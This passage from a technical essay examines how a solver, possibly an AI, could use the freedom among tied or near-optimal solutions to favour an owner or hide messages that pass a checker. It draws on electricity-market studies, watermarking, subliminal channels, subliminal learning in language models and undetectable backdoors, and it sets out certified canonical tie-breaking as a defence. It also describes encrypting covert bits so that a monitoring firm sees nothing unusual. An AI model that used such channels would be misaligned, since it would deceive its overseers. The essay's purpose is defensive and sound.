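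A small gap doesn't limit these changes because the objective leaves out what buyers pay sellers. It counts the value of electricity and the cost of producing it, while the payments between the two sides cancel. A tolerance limits a side effect only if that effect makes the objective worse. In the delivery example where depot B was more expensive, each delivery moved to B added 1 to the cost, so the tolerance also limited B's gain. But a higher electricity price can move millions of dollars from buyers to generators without adding to the cost of production.

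### Do the differences cancel out over a year?

If each day's choice favoured different owners at random, the gains and losses would largely cancel over time. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) tested this in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* by scheduling the New England power system for all of 2005, with make-whole payments and with tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. The tolerance did not affect the schedules of 105 generators, 25 of which never ran. Some of the others earned very different amounts depending on the tolerance.

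One generator's profit for the year was $7.3 million at the 1% tolerance, $13.9 million at 0.01%, $9.2 million at 0.0001% and $8.1 million under the optimal schedules. The range is 81% of that $8.1 million. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% raised the largest gain by any generator from $0.7 million to $5.8 million but reduced the largest loss from $2.1 million to $0.8 million.

A single hour can account for much of a year's difference. On 16 September, another generator produced almost the same amount under the 0.01% schedule as under the optimal one but earned $234,000 less. In one afternoon hour, the price was $502 per MWh under the optimal schedule and $60 under the 0.01% schedule. Flexible stations, which often run for only a few hours on the busiest days, had the most variable profits. Sioshansi and Tignor worry that this risk could discourage investors from building them.

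Sioshansi and Tignor attribute the persistence to the cost of switching generators on and off, which makes a generator that runs today more likely to run tomorrow. Eldridge and O'Neill add that the solver is deterministic, so similar days are likely to produce similar winners. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), a study from Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, instead describes the choice among schedules at gaps of 0.1% and 0.001% as random, and examines how it affects owners' revenues under several pricing schemes. The New England results do not look like a fair daily lottery, although an owner may well experience the choice as random. Those results may overstate the persistence, because Sioshansi and Tignor had offers for only one day and reused them all year. In a real market, some owners would change their offers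 in response to the schedules they received.

### A price that ignores the schedule

Johnson and his co-authors, and Sioshansi and his, saw unstable profits as a consequence of central scheduling. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2020), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, trace them to the way operators calculate prices. To compare pricing rules, they define the payment redistribution of a schedule as

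Δ = |change in consumers' surplus| + Σ |change in each generator's profit|,

where every change is relative to the optimal schedule. If $250 moves from one generator to another, Δ is $500, because the loss and the gain both count.

Their example has 15 generators and a demand of 225 MWh, plus a tiny extra amount that settles which generator sets the price:

| Type | Number | Possible output (MWh) | Cost per MWh |
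|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 or 25 | $15 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 to 25 | $10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 to 25 | $25 |

The cheapest plan runs all five generators of type 2 and four of type 1, at a cost of $2,750. Any one of the five type 1 generators can stay off without changing the total, so there are five tied schedules. Under the standard rule, the price is $25, because only a type 3 generator can supply a tiny extra amount of power without a large change elsewhere. Each type 1 generator that runs makes a profit of $250, and the one left off makes nothing. Swapping the idle generator with a running one therefore moves $250 between their owners without changing the system's total cost.

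The alternative is to calculate the price from a relaxation in which any generator may be partly on, regardless of the chosen schedule. A fraction of a type 1 generator could then supply the extra amount, so the price is $15. At that price, a type 1 generator makes no profit whether it runs or not, so its owner has no reason to care which schedule the solver picks.

The general argument assumes the price λ is the same for every schedule. The most a generator could earn by choosing its own output at that price is then also the same for every schedule. Its lost opportunity cost is that maximum minus what it earns from sales under the operator's schedule. If a schedule costs z and its supply exactly meets the requirements, the generators' lost opportunity costs add up to z − L(λ), where L(λ) is the lower bound on the cost of any schedule that Lagrangian relaxation gives at price λ.

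Side-payments may cover some or all of a generator's lost opportunity cost but no more. Its profit under any schedule therefore lies between its maximum and its maximum minus the lost opportunity cost. Between two schedules, its profit can change by no more than the two lost opportunity costs combined. A similar argument limits the change for consumers. If z* is the cost of the optimal schedule, the total is

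Δ ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L(λ)).

The first term is small when the solver finds a solution close to the optimum. The second is small when the price, used as a dual value, gives a lower bound close to the true minimum. Eldridge and colleagues also give a looser version that needs only the solver's proven gap and the value of the relaxation, so an operator can calculate it without knowing the optimum.

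In the example, a constant price is not enough because of the second term. The standard price is $25 for all five tied schedules, but it gives a lower bound on cost of only $2,500. This is $250 below the true minimum and allows Δ to reach $1,000. The price of $15 gives a lower bound of $2,750, so Δ can be at most a trivial amount.

### Results on grid-scale cases

Eldridge and colleagues tested four pricing rules on two sets of problems. One was a standard test system with 96 generators, and the other had about 1,000 generators and used data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Each schedule cost at most about 0.1% more than the proven minimum. The table shows the average redistribution as a percentage of production cost.

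| Which generators can be partly on when the price is set? | Does the price depend on the schedule? | 96 generators | About 1,000 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard rule) | Yes | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Only those in the chosen schedule | Yes | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| All, with a loose relaxation | No | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| All, with a tight relaxation | No | 0.12% | 0.01% |

On the large cases, the tight relaxation reduced redistribution by a factor of about 80. The second rule only weakens the link between schedule and price, since generators outside the chosen schedule still have no effect on the price. It made redistribution much worse on the smaller system, so weakening the link is not a reliable substitute for removing it.

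In an earlier working paper, *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) collected 100 schedules for a PJM case with 1,011 generators. All were within 0.1% of the optimum, which is the tolerance used by MISO, the operator for much of the central United States. Each schedule cost about $29.5 million to run, and the most expensive cost only $28,324 more than the cheapest. Under standard prices, consumers paid between $48.2 million and $55.9 million for energy, depending on which schedule the operator used. Under prices from the tight relaxation, they paid $53.7 million with every schedule.

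Operators have reason to hesitate, because the ideal price of this kind, the convex hull price, maximises L(λ) and can be difficult to compute for a real market. *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm* (2019) reports exact convex hull prices for all its test instances within an hour, the time MISO allows for its day-ahead pricing run. MISO uses a variant that is closer to the partial reform, since it lets generators outside the schedule influence the price only in narrow circumstances.

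The new price can also give generators a reason to depart from their schedules. In the 2018 working paper, 43% of generators could have earned more by doing so under the tight relaxation, compared with 13% under standard prices, although the average gain was smaller, at $155 instead of $697. The operator would need penalties or further payments to keep them on schedule.

But standard prices create bad incentives too. In the 15-generator example, a type 1 owner can avoid being the one left off by insisting on running at any price. If all five type 1 owners do this, the price falls to $10, each loses $125, and the electricity costs $2,875 to produce instead of $2,750. Make-whole payments have also led to manipulation. Eldridge and colleagues cite JP Morgan's conduct in California, which ended in a $410 million settlement.

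The choice among near-optimal solutions also matters less when demand responds to prices. Sioshansi and Tignor found that the largest difference in the hourly energy price, before congestion costs, fell from $130 to $26 per MWh if consumers used 1% less electricity for every 10% rise in price.

### If the solver were dishonest

The differences measured for New England and PJM are lower limits on what a dishonest solver could achieve. They come from schedules that honest solvers happened to find, and the 100 PJM schedules often differ only slightly from one another. A solver that favoured one owner would search the acceptable set for the schedule that paid that owner most.

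An operator could look for the upper limit on one owner's profit with the same test used for depot B's deliveries. This is hard under standard pricing, because profit depends on output multiplied by price, and the price comes from a second optimisation that changes with the schedule. If the price is fixed in advance, profit is linear in the schedule, and the test becomes an ordinary integer program with a certifiable bound.

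The limit on Δ also applies to dishonest solvers, since its proof does not depend on how the solver chose the schedule. The proof does require the price to be the same for every schedule, so a trusted program should calculate the price. Several prices can be optimal for the same relaxation, and a solver that supplied the price could choose among them.

Even with a fixed price, the solver in the 15-generator example can also still choose which type 1 station stays off, which affects how much pollution the people nearby breathe. It can still use the five tied schedules to send up to 2.3 bits of information a day.

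The operator would struggle to detect a dishonest solver from profits alone. In the New England simulation, changing the tolerance nearly doubled one generator's annual profit, so a solver that added a few per cent to a favoured owner's income would be hard to distinguish from an honest one with different settings.

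## Has anyone hidden information or aims in solutions that pass the check?

Since the 1990s, chip designers have hidden signatures in solutions to hard optimisation problems. The marked solutions scored as well, or nearly as well, as unmarked ones on the usual quality measures. The evidence about AI systems is less direct. Language models can pass on preferences through data that looks unrelated to them, and a theorem shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model whose accuracy looks normal. But none of these studies gave an AI system several solutions with the same score and a hidden reason to prefer one of them.

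### A signature in an exam timetable

*Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection* (Kahng, Lach and colleagues, 1998) proposed a way to show that a company copied a chip design rather than creating it independently. Before solving a design problem, the owner adds constraints derived from a signature. Every solution to the problem with these constraints also solves the original one, but a solution found without the signature is unlikely to meet all of them. If a rival's design does, the rival probably copied the owner's.

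In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give connected points different colours while using as few colours as possible. Suppose a school wants to schedule five exams, A to E, in as few time slots as possible, and some students take both A and B, others B and C, C and D, D and E, or E and A. Two slots are not enough, because the exams from A to E would have to alternate between them, which would put E in the same slot as A. With three slots, one exam has a slot to itself and the other four form two pairs. Any of the five exams can be the one on its own, so there are five optimal timetables.

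In *Analysis of Watermarking Techniques for Graph Coloring Problem*, also from 1998, Qu and Potkonjak hide one bit of a message at each point of the graph. For exam A, the next two exams that don't clash with it are C and D. The owner pretends that A clashes with C to hide a 0, or with D to hide a 1. For exam B, the two candidates are D and E. The signature 01 therefore adds the false clashes A–C and B–E. Only two of the five timetables respect both, the one where A has a slot to itself and the one where B does. Both use three slots, so the proof that two slots are not enough certifies that they are optimal, as it does for the other timetables.

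A random timetable would carry this signature two times in five, so the signature is useless as evidence here. That chance falls quickly as the problem grows and the owner adds more constraints.

This kind of mark lets a reader confirm a signature but not necessarily read it. The signature 00 would add the clashes A–C and B–D, and the timetable with B alone avoids those too, so a reader could not tell from that timetable whether the signature was 00 or 01. A shared numbering, as with the delivery plans, would work better for sending a readable message.

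### What the marks cost

Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, in *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design*, tested signatures on industrial chips with commercial layout software. The software arranges thousands of small circuits, or cells, in rows and tries to keep the wires between them short. The signature picks some of the cells and assigns each to either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered row. The researchers took a finished layout and swapped cells until most of the chosen ones were in the right kind of row. Each cell has an even chance of being there anyway, which makes it easy to calculate how often a mark would appear by accident. These are the results for a chip with 9,011 cells:

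| Cells in the signature | Cells in the right kind of row | Wire length (10⁸ units) | Increase | Chance of a match this good by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.38 | – | – |
| 56 | 52 | 6.40 | 0.3% | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 224 | 189 | 6.42 | 0.6% | 4.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 896 | 786 | 6.51 | 2.0% | 7.3 × 10⁻¹²⁷ |
| 1,792 | 1,526 | 6.62 | 3.8% | 8.3 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |

Nobody would notice a 0.3% loss here, because the researchers had no proof of how short the wires could be. A certificate with a tight tolerance could have exposed the mark if the original layout was close to optimal.

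A graph colouring can carry a hidden mark even when the tolerance is zero, so that only optimal solutions pass. Compilers use graph colouring to assign a program's variables to a processor's registers. For one such graph, with a known optimum of 54 registers, Qu and Potkonjak found a 54-register assignment that carried an 864-bit message. On a smaller graph, adding a 188-bit message raised the number of registers from 31 to 32. Qu and Potkonjak also prove that in large random graphs, an owner can make a signature arbitrarily convincing with at most one extra colour.

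The number of solutions limits how convincing a signature can be. The first example in *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection* is a logic problem with 14 yes-or-no variables and 556 solutions. The researchers turned a 113-character text into 38 constraints, which left two solutions. The chance of an accidental match is therefore 2 in 556, or 0.36% (the paper misprints it as 0.00496), regardless of the text's length.

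Trying to remove a mark can degrade a design more than adding it does. On another chip, Kahng, Mantik and colleagues swapped nearby pairs of cells at random, with one swap for every ten cells. The wires became 27% longer, yet the probability of a 56-cell signature matching as well by chance was still only 4 × 10⁻¹³. The test assumed that a thief didn't know how the scheme worked and lacked the resources to solve the problem again from scratch, which would remove the mark. Van Le and Desmedt (2003), in *Cryptanalysis of UCLA Watermarking Schemes for Intellectual Property Protection*, later examined schemes of this kind from the attacker's side.

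In all this work, people chose the marks for an honest purpose. Two extensions come closer to the case of an untrusted solver. Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001), in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, point out that a design tool could put its own mark in everything it produces. Qu and Potkonjak (2000), in *Fingerprinting Intellectual Property Using Constraint-Addition*, give each customer a different solution that works equally well, so that the owner can trace an illegal copy. The solution then depends on the customer's identity, which is unrelated to the problem.

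The same research helps explain why it is hard to prove that a solver has hidden something. A dishonest rival could search for a "ghost signature", one that happens to fit a design although nobody put it there. Someone who suspects a solver could similarly be misled by trying many codes until a plan seems to contain a message. Kahng, Lach and colleagues suggest accepting a signature only if the chance of an accidental match is very small, for example 2⁻⁵⁶, so that such a search would take too much computation. One plan for the 20 tied deliveries can never meet that standard, because a lottery would produce any given plan with probability 2⁻²⁰. Three days of plans could meet it if a code fixed in advance predicted all of them exactly.

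### The subliminal channel

Cryptographers had the idea earlier. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) develops a scheme that Simmons first presented in 1983, after work on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The receiver must be able to tell that monitoring data sent from the host country is genuine. The host insists on decrypting every message before it goes out, to check that it contains only what both sides have agreed.

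Suppose every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text with the host's key. The host decrypts the form the sender chose, finds the expected text and lets the message through. The receiver knows how to make both forms, so it can tell which one arrived and learns one hidden bit.

Digital signatures allow much longer hidden messages. In ElGamal's scheme, which Simmons discusses, the signer picks a new secret random number for each signature, so the same document has a huge number of valid signatures. Simmons replaces the random number with the hidden message. The signature still passes the public check, and an accomplice who holds the signer's secret key can recover the message, which can be about as long as the open one. Simmons's other main example relied on a signature scheme that Pollard broke within a week of the conference, but the principle didn't depend on that scheme.

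A signature scheme used this way closely parallels a solver that sends covert messages. The check is exact, many answers pass it, the sender chooses among them deliberately, and only someone with the key can read the message. The main difference is that a signature scheme has no objective to optimise. It has so many valid answers because its designers wanted the choice to be random, whereas the number of ties in an optimisation problem depends on the problem.

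Encryption would also make the solver's messages harder to find. A solver that sent plain text through the tied delivery plans might leave patterns in them. If it first combined each message with a secret random key, its plans would look like the results of a fair lottery, and a firm that monitored depot B's share would see nothing unusual.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's output can carry information that nobody set out to encode, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they trained a second model, the student, on the lists and asked for its favourite animal. The student named the teacher's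 favourite more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher produced 30,000 lists of up to ten numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 for training. They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, although it varied a good deal. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student of a Trump-favouring teacher. But Qwen students of teachers that liked elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transferred preferences less well than numbers, and the French model Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

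The lists themselves showed little sign of the teacher's preference for pandas. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell that teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When they allowed only one-digit numbers, the effect grew stronger for nearly every animal. They had also expected it to weaken here, because the teacher would have less room to encode anything. The result is consistent with the limits on covert capacity, because the training data still had far more room than the teacher needed. A list of ten single digits can carry 33 bits, so 10,000 lists can carry over 300,000 bits, and identifying one animal out of ten takes fewer than four.

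Other researchers doubt the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the text before the question. Students that saw Qwen's standard introduction in both training and testing mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of their answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The figure was 12.9% when the researchers left the introduction out of the test. It reached 97.9% when the introduction in both training and testing named ChatGPT instead.

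The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA with a single add-on size, so it doesn't answer this criticism. That size may also explain some of the uneven results. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly at the size used in the reproduction but strongly at a size eight times larger. They could not test their explanation on the original OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

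Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same base model, as the original explanation held. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. For example, students of an OLMo teacher that favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between models with different starting weights, different sizes and different architectures. Its models were much smaller, and the two with different architectures split text into tokens in similar ways. Both results may be right, since an effect can be statistically significant but too weak to change many answers.

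Students can pick up more than a teacher's favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data. Other students, trained only on numbers, tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. The transfer is imprecise, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for similar things also rise, often by more than the preference the teacher had.

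Subliminal learning differs from the solver's case. The teacher's answers had to pass a filter that accepted any list in the right format, and no certificate was required. There is no sign that the teacher was trying to reach a student, although the usual instructions did tell it to "imbue" its answers with love for the animal. The student was another model and needed no agreed code, while a person looking at the numbers would have learned nothing.

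The closest practical parallel is a firm that trains a new solver on the old solver's plans. Even if the checker confirms that every plan in the training data is optimal, the new solver might still inherit the old one's preference for depot B. None of these studies tested this with certified plans, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that any such inheritance would depend heavily on how the firm trained the new solver.

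### A backdoor behind ordinary accuracy

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave on inputs an attacker has prepared. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can return a classifier with ordinary measured accuracy and a backdoor that nobody else can feasibly detect.

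One version of the result holds for any model if inspectors can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The other covers certain training methods that rely on random features. In that version, inspectors cannot detect the backdoor even if they have the model's weights and training data. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheat only when choosing the random numbers.

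That second version is very close to residual freedom. Training can produce many models that would pass the same accuracy test, and the trainer deliberately uses the random numbers to select a harmful one that only the trainer, or someone with the trainer's secret, can exploit. But the accuracy test does not certify optimality, and the theorem shows only that a trainer could do this, not that any AI system has.

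A delivery plan can't contain a backdoor of this sort, because it consists only of 20 assignments, all of which the firm can read. The theorem matters more when the solver returns a program, as AlphaEvolve does. A program will run on inputs nobody has tried, and a good score on the test cases doesn't rule out bad behaviour on those inputs. Human review helps only if the code is simple enough for reviewers to understand what it does in every case.

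*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) deals with removing backdoors without detecting them first. Similarly, a user who can't tell whether a solver chose honestly among tied plans can fix a rule in advance that leaves the solver only one plan to return.

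## Can a fixed tie-breaking rule decide which solution is returned?

A rule fixed in advance can decide which of several tied solutions the user receives, as long as the solver has to prove it followed the rule. Without that proof, an untrusted solver could return any tied solution and claim it had followed the rule. Existing tools can produce such proofs for many problems, but the solver has to find the exact optimum, which may take far longer than finding a solution within 2% of it.

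### Ways to single out one solution

We call the solution that a rule selects the canonical solution. The best-known rule selects the first solution in lexicographic order. The user puts the variables in a fixed order, and the first variable on which two solutions differ decides which comes first, as letters do in a dictionary. If we write 0 for depot A and 1 for depot B, a delivery plan becomes a string of 20 digits. The smallest string is twenty zeros, the plan that uses only depot A. Different plans have different strings, so two plans can't tie for first place. *Canonical Truncation for Mixed-Integer and Combinatorial n-Fold Optimization* (2026) describes this choice as a common approach and uses it to speed up solving integer programs made of many similar blocks.

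The user can instead choose among the cheapest solutions by a second objective, such as the total distance driven. This works only if the second objective has a single best solution. When the variables can take fractional values, one objective that always has a single best solution is the least norm. We square every variable, add up the squares and take the solution with the smallest total. Suppose two optimal solutions x and y of a linear program shared the smallest total T. The point halfway between them would also be optimal, and its total would be

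‖(x + y)/2‖² = T − ‖x − y‖²/4,

which is less than T. So x and y could not both have had the smallest total.

If the depots could share a delivery, with one variable for each depot's share, the least-norm plan would split every delivery equally between them, because ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0². But the argument depends on the point halfway between two plans, which isn't a valid plan when deliveries can't be split. Every whole-number plan has the same sum of squares, 20, so choosing the least norm leaves all 1,048,576 plans tied.

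Some solutions differ only in their labels, such as plans that swap two identical vans. A normal form is enough to settle the choice among these. The firm can number the vans by the lowest-numbered delivery each one carries, so the van with delivery 1 is always van 1. A trusted program can do this after the solver has answered, without a proof from the solver. Five identical vans, all in use, can be numbered in 120 ways, so renumbering removes 6.9 bits of covert capacity, but it doesn't restrict the choice of depot.

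### Proving the choice in stages

To prove that a plan is lexicographically first among the cheapest, the solver can work through a series of ordinary optimisation problems:

1. Minimise the cost. The solver returns a certificate that the minimum is 100.
2. Add the constraint that the cost must not exceed 100, and minimise the first variable.
3. Fix the first variable at its minimum, and minimise the second.
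4. Continue until every variable has a fixed value.

The checker tests a certificate at each stage. With 20 deliveries there are 21 stages, and only one plan is left after the last. In the tied case, every variable has a minimum of 0, so the procedure returns the plan that uses depot A for every delivery.

Most of these stages need no separate proof. If the final plan has a 0 for some delivery, the plan shows that 0 was possible, and a yes-or-no variable can't be lower. The solver only needs a proof where the plan has a 1. Suppose a contract entitles depot B to at least three deliveries. The canonical plan then sends the first 17 from A and the last three from B. For delivery 18, the solver has to prove that A could not have made it as well, because that would have left only two deliveries for B. The whole plan needs four proofs, one for the cost and one for each of B's deliveries.

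The stages also don't need very small gaps. A yes-or-no variable has a minimum of 0 or 1, so any lower bound above 0 proves that the minimum is 1. If all costs are whole numbers, a proof that every plan costs more than 99 shows that every plan costs at least 100. When costs are not whole numbers, the cost limit in the second stage has to be exactly right, and rounding errors become a problem.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* introduced a mode for this situation that uses exact fractions and continues until the gap is zero. On a standard set of test problems, with a two-hour limit for each, the exact mode solved 161 instances and the normal mode solved 342. The exact mode was also about ten times slower. When the features that the exact mode still lacks were switched off, the normal mode solved only 235 instances, so those features account for more than half of the difference in solved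 instances.

A trusted program has to write the problem for each stage, because a dishonest solver could leave out the cost limit or one of the earlier decisions. At every stage, the firm also has to compare the constraints in the certificate file with the ones it intended, as the separate checker in *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* does.

The firm must also refuse plans that are only partly canonical. If the firm lets the solver stop early when the later stages take too long, a solver that stops after fixing five deliveries keeps its choice over the other 15, which leaves it 15 bits of freedom.

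For linear programs, a single certificate can replace the stages. Some airlines assign work according to pilots' preferences in order of seniority, so a junior pilot's preferences only decide among schedules that are equally good for everyone more senior. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) extends linear programming theory to ordered goals like these. It gives a condition on a solution's basis, the set of variables that determines the solution, which guarantees that the solution is optimal for the whole ordered list. If the problem has a solution and its goals are bounded, some basis meets the condition.

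### Small penalties instead of stages

A shortcut needs only one stage. The user adds a small penalty for each delivery from depot B, starting at 2⁻¹ for the first delivery and halving each time, down to 2⁻²⁰ for the last. The penalties add up to less than 1, so a plan that costs 101 can never beat one that costs 100. Each penalty is also larger than all the later ones combined, so tied plans now rank in lexicographic order. The all-A plan still costs 100 and is the only optimum.

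The next-best plan sends only the last delivery from B. It costs 2⁻²⁰ (about 0.00000095) more. To exclude it, the solver has to prove a gap smaller than that, about one part in 10⁸ of the cost. Gurobi's default tolerance is roughly 10,000 times looser. The table shows how many plans still pass when we add the penalties to the tied case.

| Tolerance | Plans that pass | Bits per plan |
|---|---|---|
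| 2% | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 0.01% (Gurobi's default) | 10,487 | 13.4 |
| 0.0001% | 105 | 6.7 |
| 0.0000001% | 1 | 0 |

At 2%, the penalties have no effect. At the default setting, they force the first six deliveries to come from A but leave the solver mostly free to choose the other 14. In general, a perturbation settles ties only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference it creates. Larger penalties would not solve the problem, because they would start to override real differences in cost.

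The range of the penalties doubles with every extra yes-or-no variable. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't represent the penalties accurately beyond about 50 variables. Random penalties need only a much smaller range, but with some risk of leaving a tie.

The user can also combine the two methods and settle ten deliveries at a time. After fixing the cost at 100, the solver minimises 512x₁ + 256x₂ + … + x₁₀, then does the same for the last ten deliveries. All the values are whole numbers, so a gap below 1 proves optimality at each stage, and the solver has to produce at most three proofs.

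### The first plan within 2%

A firm that can't close the optimality gap might ask for the lexicographically first plan within 2% of the optimum. The firm then has to decide what the 2% is measured from. If it is measured from the lower bound that the solver has proved, the solver can change which plan is returned by proving a weaker bound.

Suppose a delivery costs 5 from A and 6 from B, and the rule prefers B wherever the budget allows. With a proved bound of 100, the budget is 102, and the first two deliveries come from B. With a bound of 99.5, the budget is 101.49, and only the first delivery comes from B. With a bound of 98.5, the budget is 100.47, and every delivery comes from A. All three bounds are true, so the checker accepts any of them, and the solver can choose among the three plans. To prevent this, the firm has to use the exact optimum, which it was trying to avoid computing,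 or set a budget in advance without knowing the optimum.

Even with a fixed budget of 102, finding the first plan is a hard search. A tolerance normally saves time because the solver can stop at any plan that is good enough. Here the solver must also prove that every earlier plan is over budget, including one that costs 102.01. Raising the threshold from 100 to 102 doesn't remove the need for that exact check. In this example, the rule also uses the whole tolerance on depot B, so the firm pays 102 every time.

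Asking for the first acceptable plan the solver finds is no better, because that plan depends on the search path, which the checker doesn't observe.

### Plans that differ only in their labels

Sorting is enough for vans, but not for a plan that is a network, such as a wiring diagram. Renumbering one component changes how every connection to it is written, so it may not be obvious that two diagrams are the same. Programs such as nauty solve this by searching through possible numberings and keeping the one that ranks highest under a fixed comparison.

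*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2021) made this kind of search certifiable. One program finds the canonical form and writes a proof that it is correct, and a second, much simpler program checks the proof. The first program solved 709 of 1,284 test graphs within a minute each, while nauty solved 1,170. The checker accepted all 709 proofs. It also caught errors that the researchers had planted, and during development it rejected false proofs caused by real bugs. Checking usually took longer than solving and writing the proof together, because the researchers designed the checker to be simple rather than fast.

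In this method, the tie-breaking rule is the algorithm itself. Banković and colleagues quote Brendan McKay, who wrote nauty, as saying that such canonical forms are "designed to be efficiently computed, rather than easily described". A user therefore has to fix the exact version of the algorithm in advance, because another correct version could give a different canonical form.

*An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* (Drecun, 2026) certifies that a list of a graph's symmetries is complete, and demonstrates this on graphs with hundreds of vertices. *The Complexity of Symmetry Breaking Beyond Lex-Leader* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2024) proves that a short condition is enough to pick one solution from each set of symmetric ones when the symmetries are those of a tree, as with a fleet of identical vans that each carry identical crates. There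 are obstacles to doing the same for symmetries in general.

If a normal form is too hard to compute, the user may not need to see the solution at all. A contributor to an online discussion of safeguarded AI, an approach that requires a proof with every output, proposed a sequence of defences. If the answer is provably unique, it has no room for a hidden message. If several answers differ only in their representation, a program should convert them to a unique representative, for example by sorting. If that is too difficult, the solution should stay in a box that only answers queries, such as a request for the next action. The user must then prove that every equivalent version of the solution would give the same answer to each query.

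In the example with two vans, a dispatcher could ask the box whether deliveries 3 and 7 travel together, but could not ask for the number of the van that carries delivery 7. The first question is easy to approve because it doesn't mention van numbers. The dispatcher can then assign each group of deliveries to an actual van.

The box has to be a trusted program, and it hides only the labels. With two vans, that reduces the solver's capacity by only one bit. The reduction would be greater with a larger fleet of identical vans. The box has no effect on a solver that favours depot B, because the dispatcher still has to ask which depot serves each customer.

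### Certified symmetry breaking

Ordinary solvers already use tie-breaking rules to save time. If two vans are interchangeable, a solver can require van 1 to carry delivery 1 and search half as many cases. This technique, called symmetry breaking, is easy to get wrong.

*Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a puzzle. The player places the numbers 1 to 8 in eight circles so that connected circles never hold consecutive numbers. Turning a solution upside down gives another solution, so we can require circle A to hold a smaller number than circle G. A left–right flip lets us require A to be smaller than B. Swapping 1 with 8, 2 with 7 and so on lets us require A to be at most 4. Each condition is safe by itself, but it is harder to see whether all three are safe together, or whether we could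 replace one with a similar condition on circles F and C. An unsafe combination could exclude every solution, and the solver would then report that the puzzle was impossible.

Their tool, VeriPB, checks such steps for problems with yes-or-no variables. To add a condition, the solver supplies a recipe that turns any solution violating it into another valid solution that is no worse and comes earlier in a stated order. If the new solution also violates the condition, the recipe applies again. Each application moves earlier in the order, so the process must end at a solution that meets the condition. The checker can confirm this from the recipe without running the process.

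VeriPB guarantees that at least one optimal solution survives, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the solver returned the canonical one. The order also comes from the proof file, and VeriPB only checks that it is a consistent order. When two plans are symmetric, a solver that favours depot B could specify an order that puts its preferred plan first, discard the other and supply a valid proof.

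To obtain a canonical solution, the trusted program has to supply the order instead, by making lexicographic order the objective. After the first certificate has established that the cheapest plan costs 100, the program has the solver minimize 2¹⁹x₁ + 2¹⁸x₂ + … + x₂₀ among plans that cost at most 100. VeriPB works with exact integers, so a second certificate then proves that the resulting plan is canonical. Bogaerts and colleagues use a similar objective when a problem has none of its own.

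Large weights are expensive, however. VeriPB originally used powers of two to express lexicographic order in its proofs, and with 1,000 variables the largest weight has about 300 digits. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, replaced these weights with extra variables that record whether two solutions have been equal so far. They tested both methods on 982 competition problems that had at least one symmetry:

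| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs written | 930 | 982 |
| Proofs accepted by VeriPB | 806 | 893 |
| Proofs accepted by a formally verified checker | 732 | 799 |

These proofs cover the added symmetry conditions and not the rest of the search. The missing cases ran into limits on time or memory.

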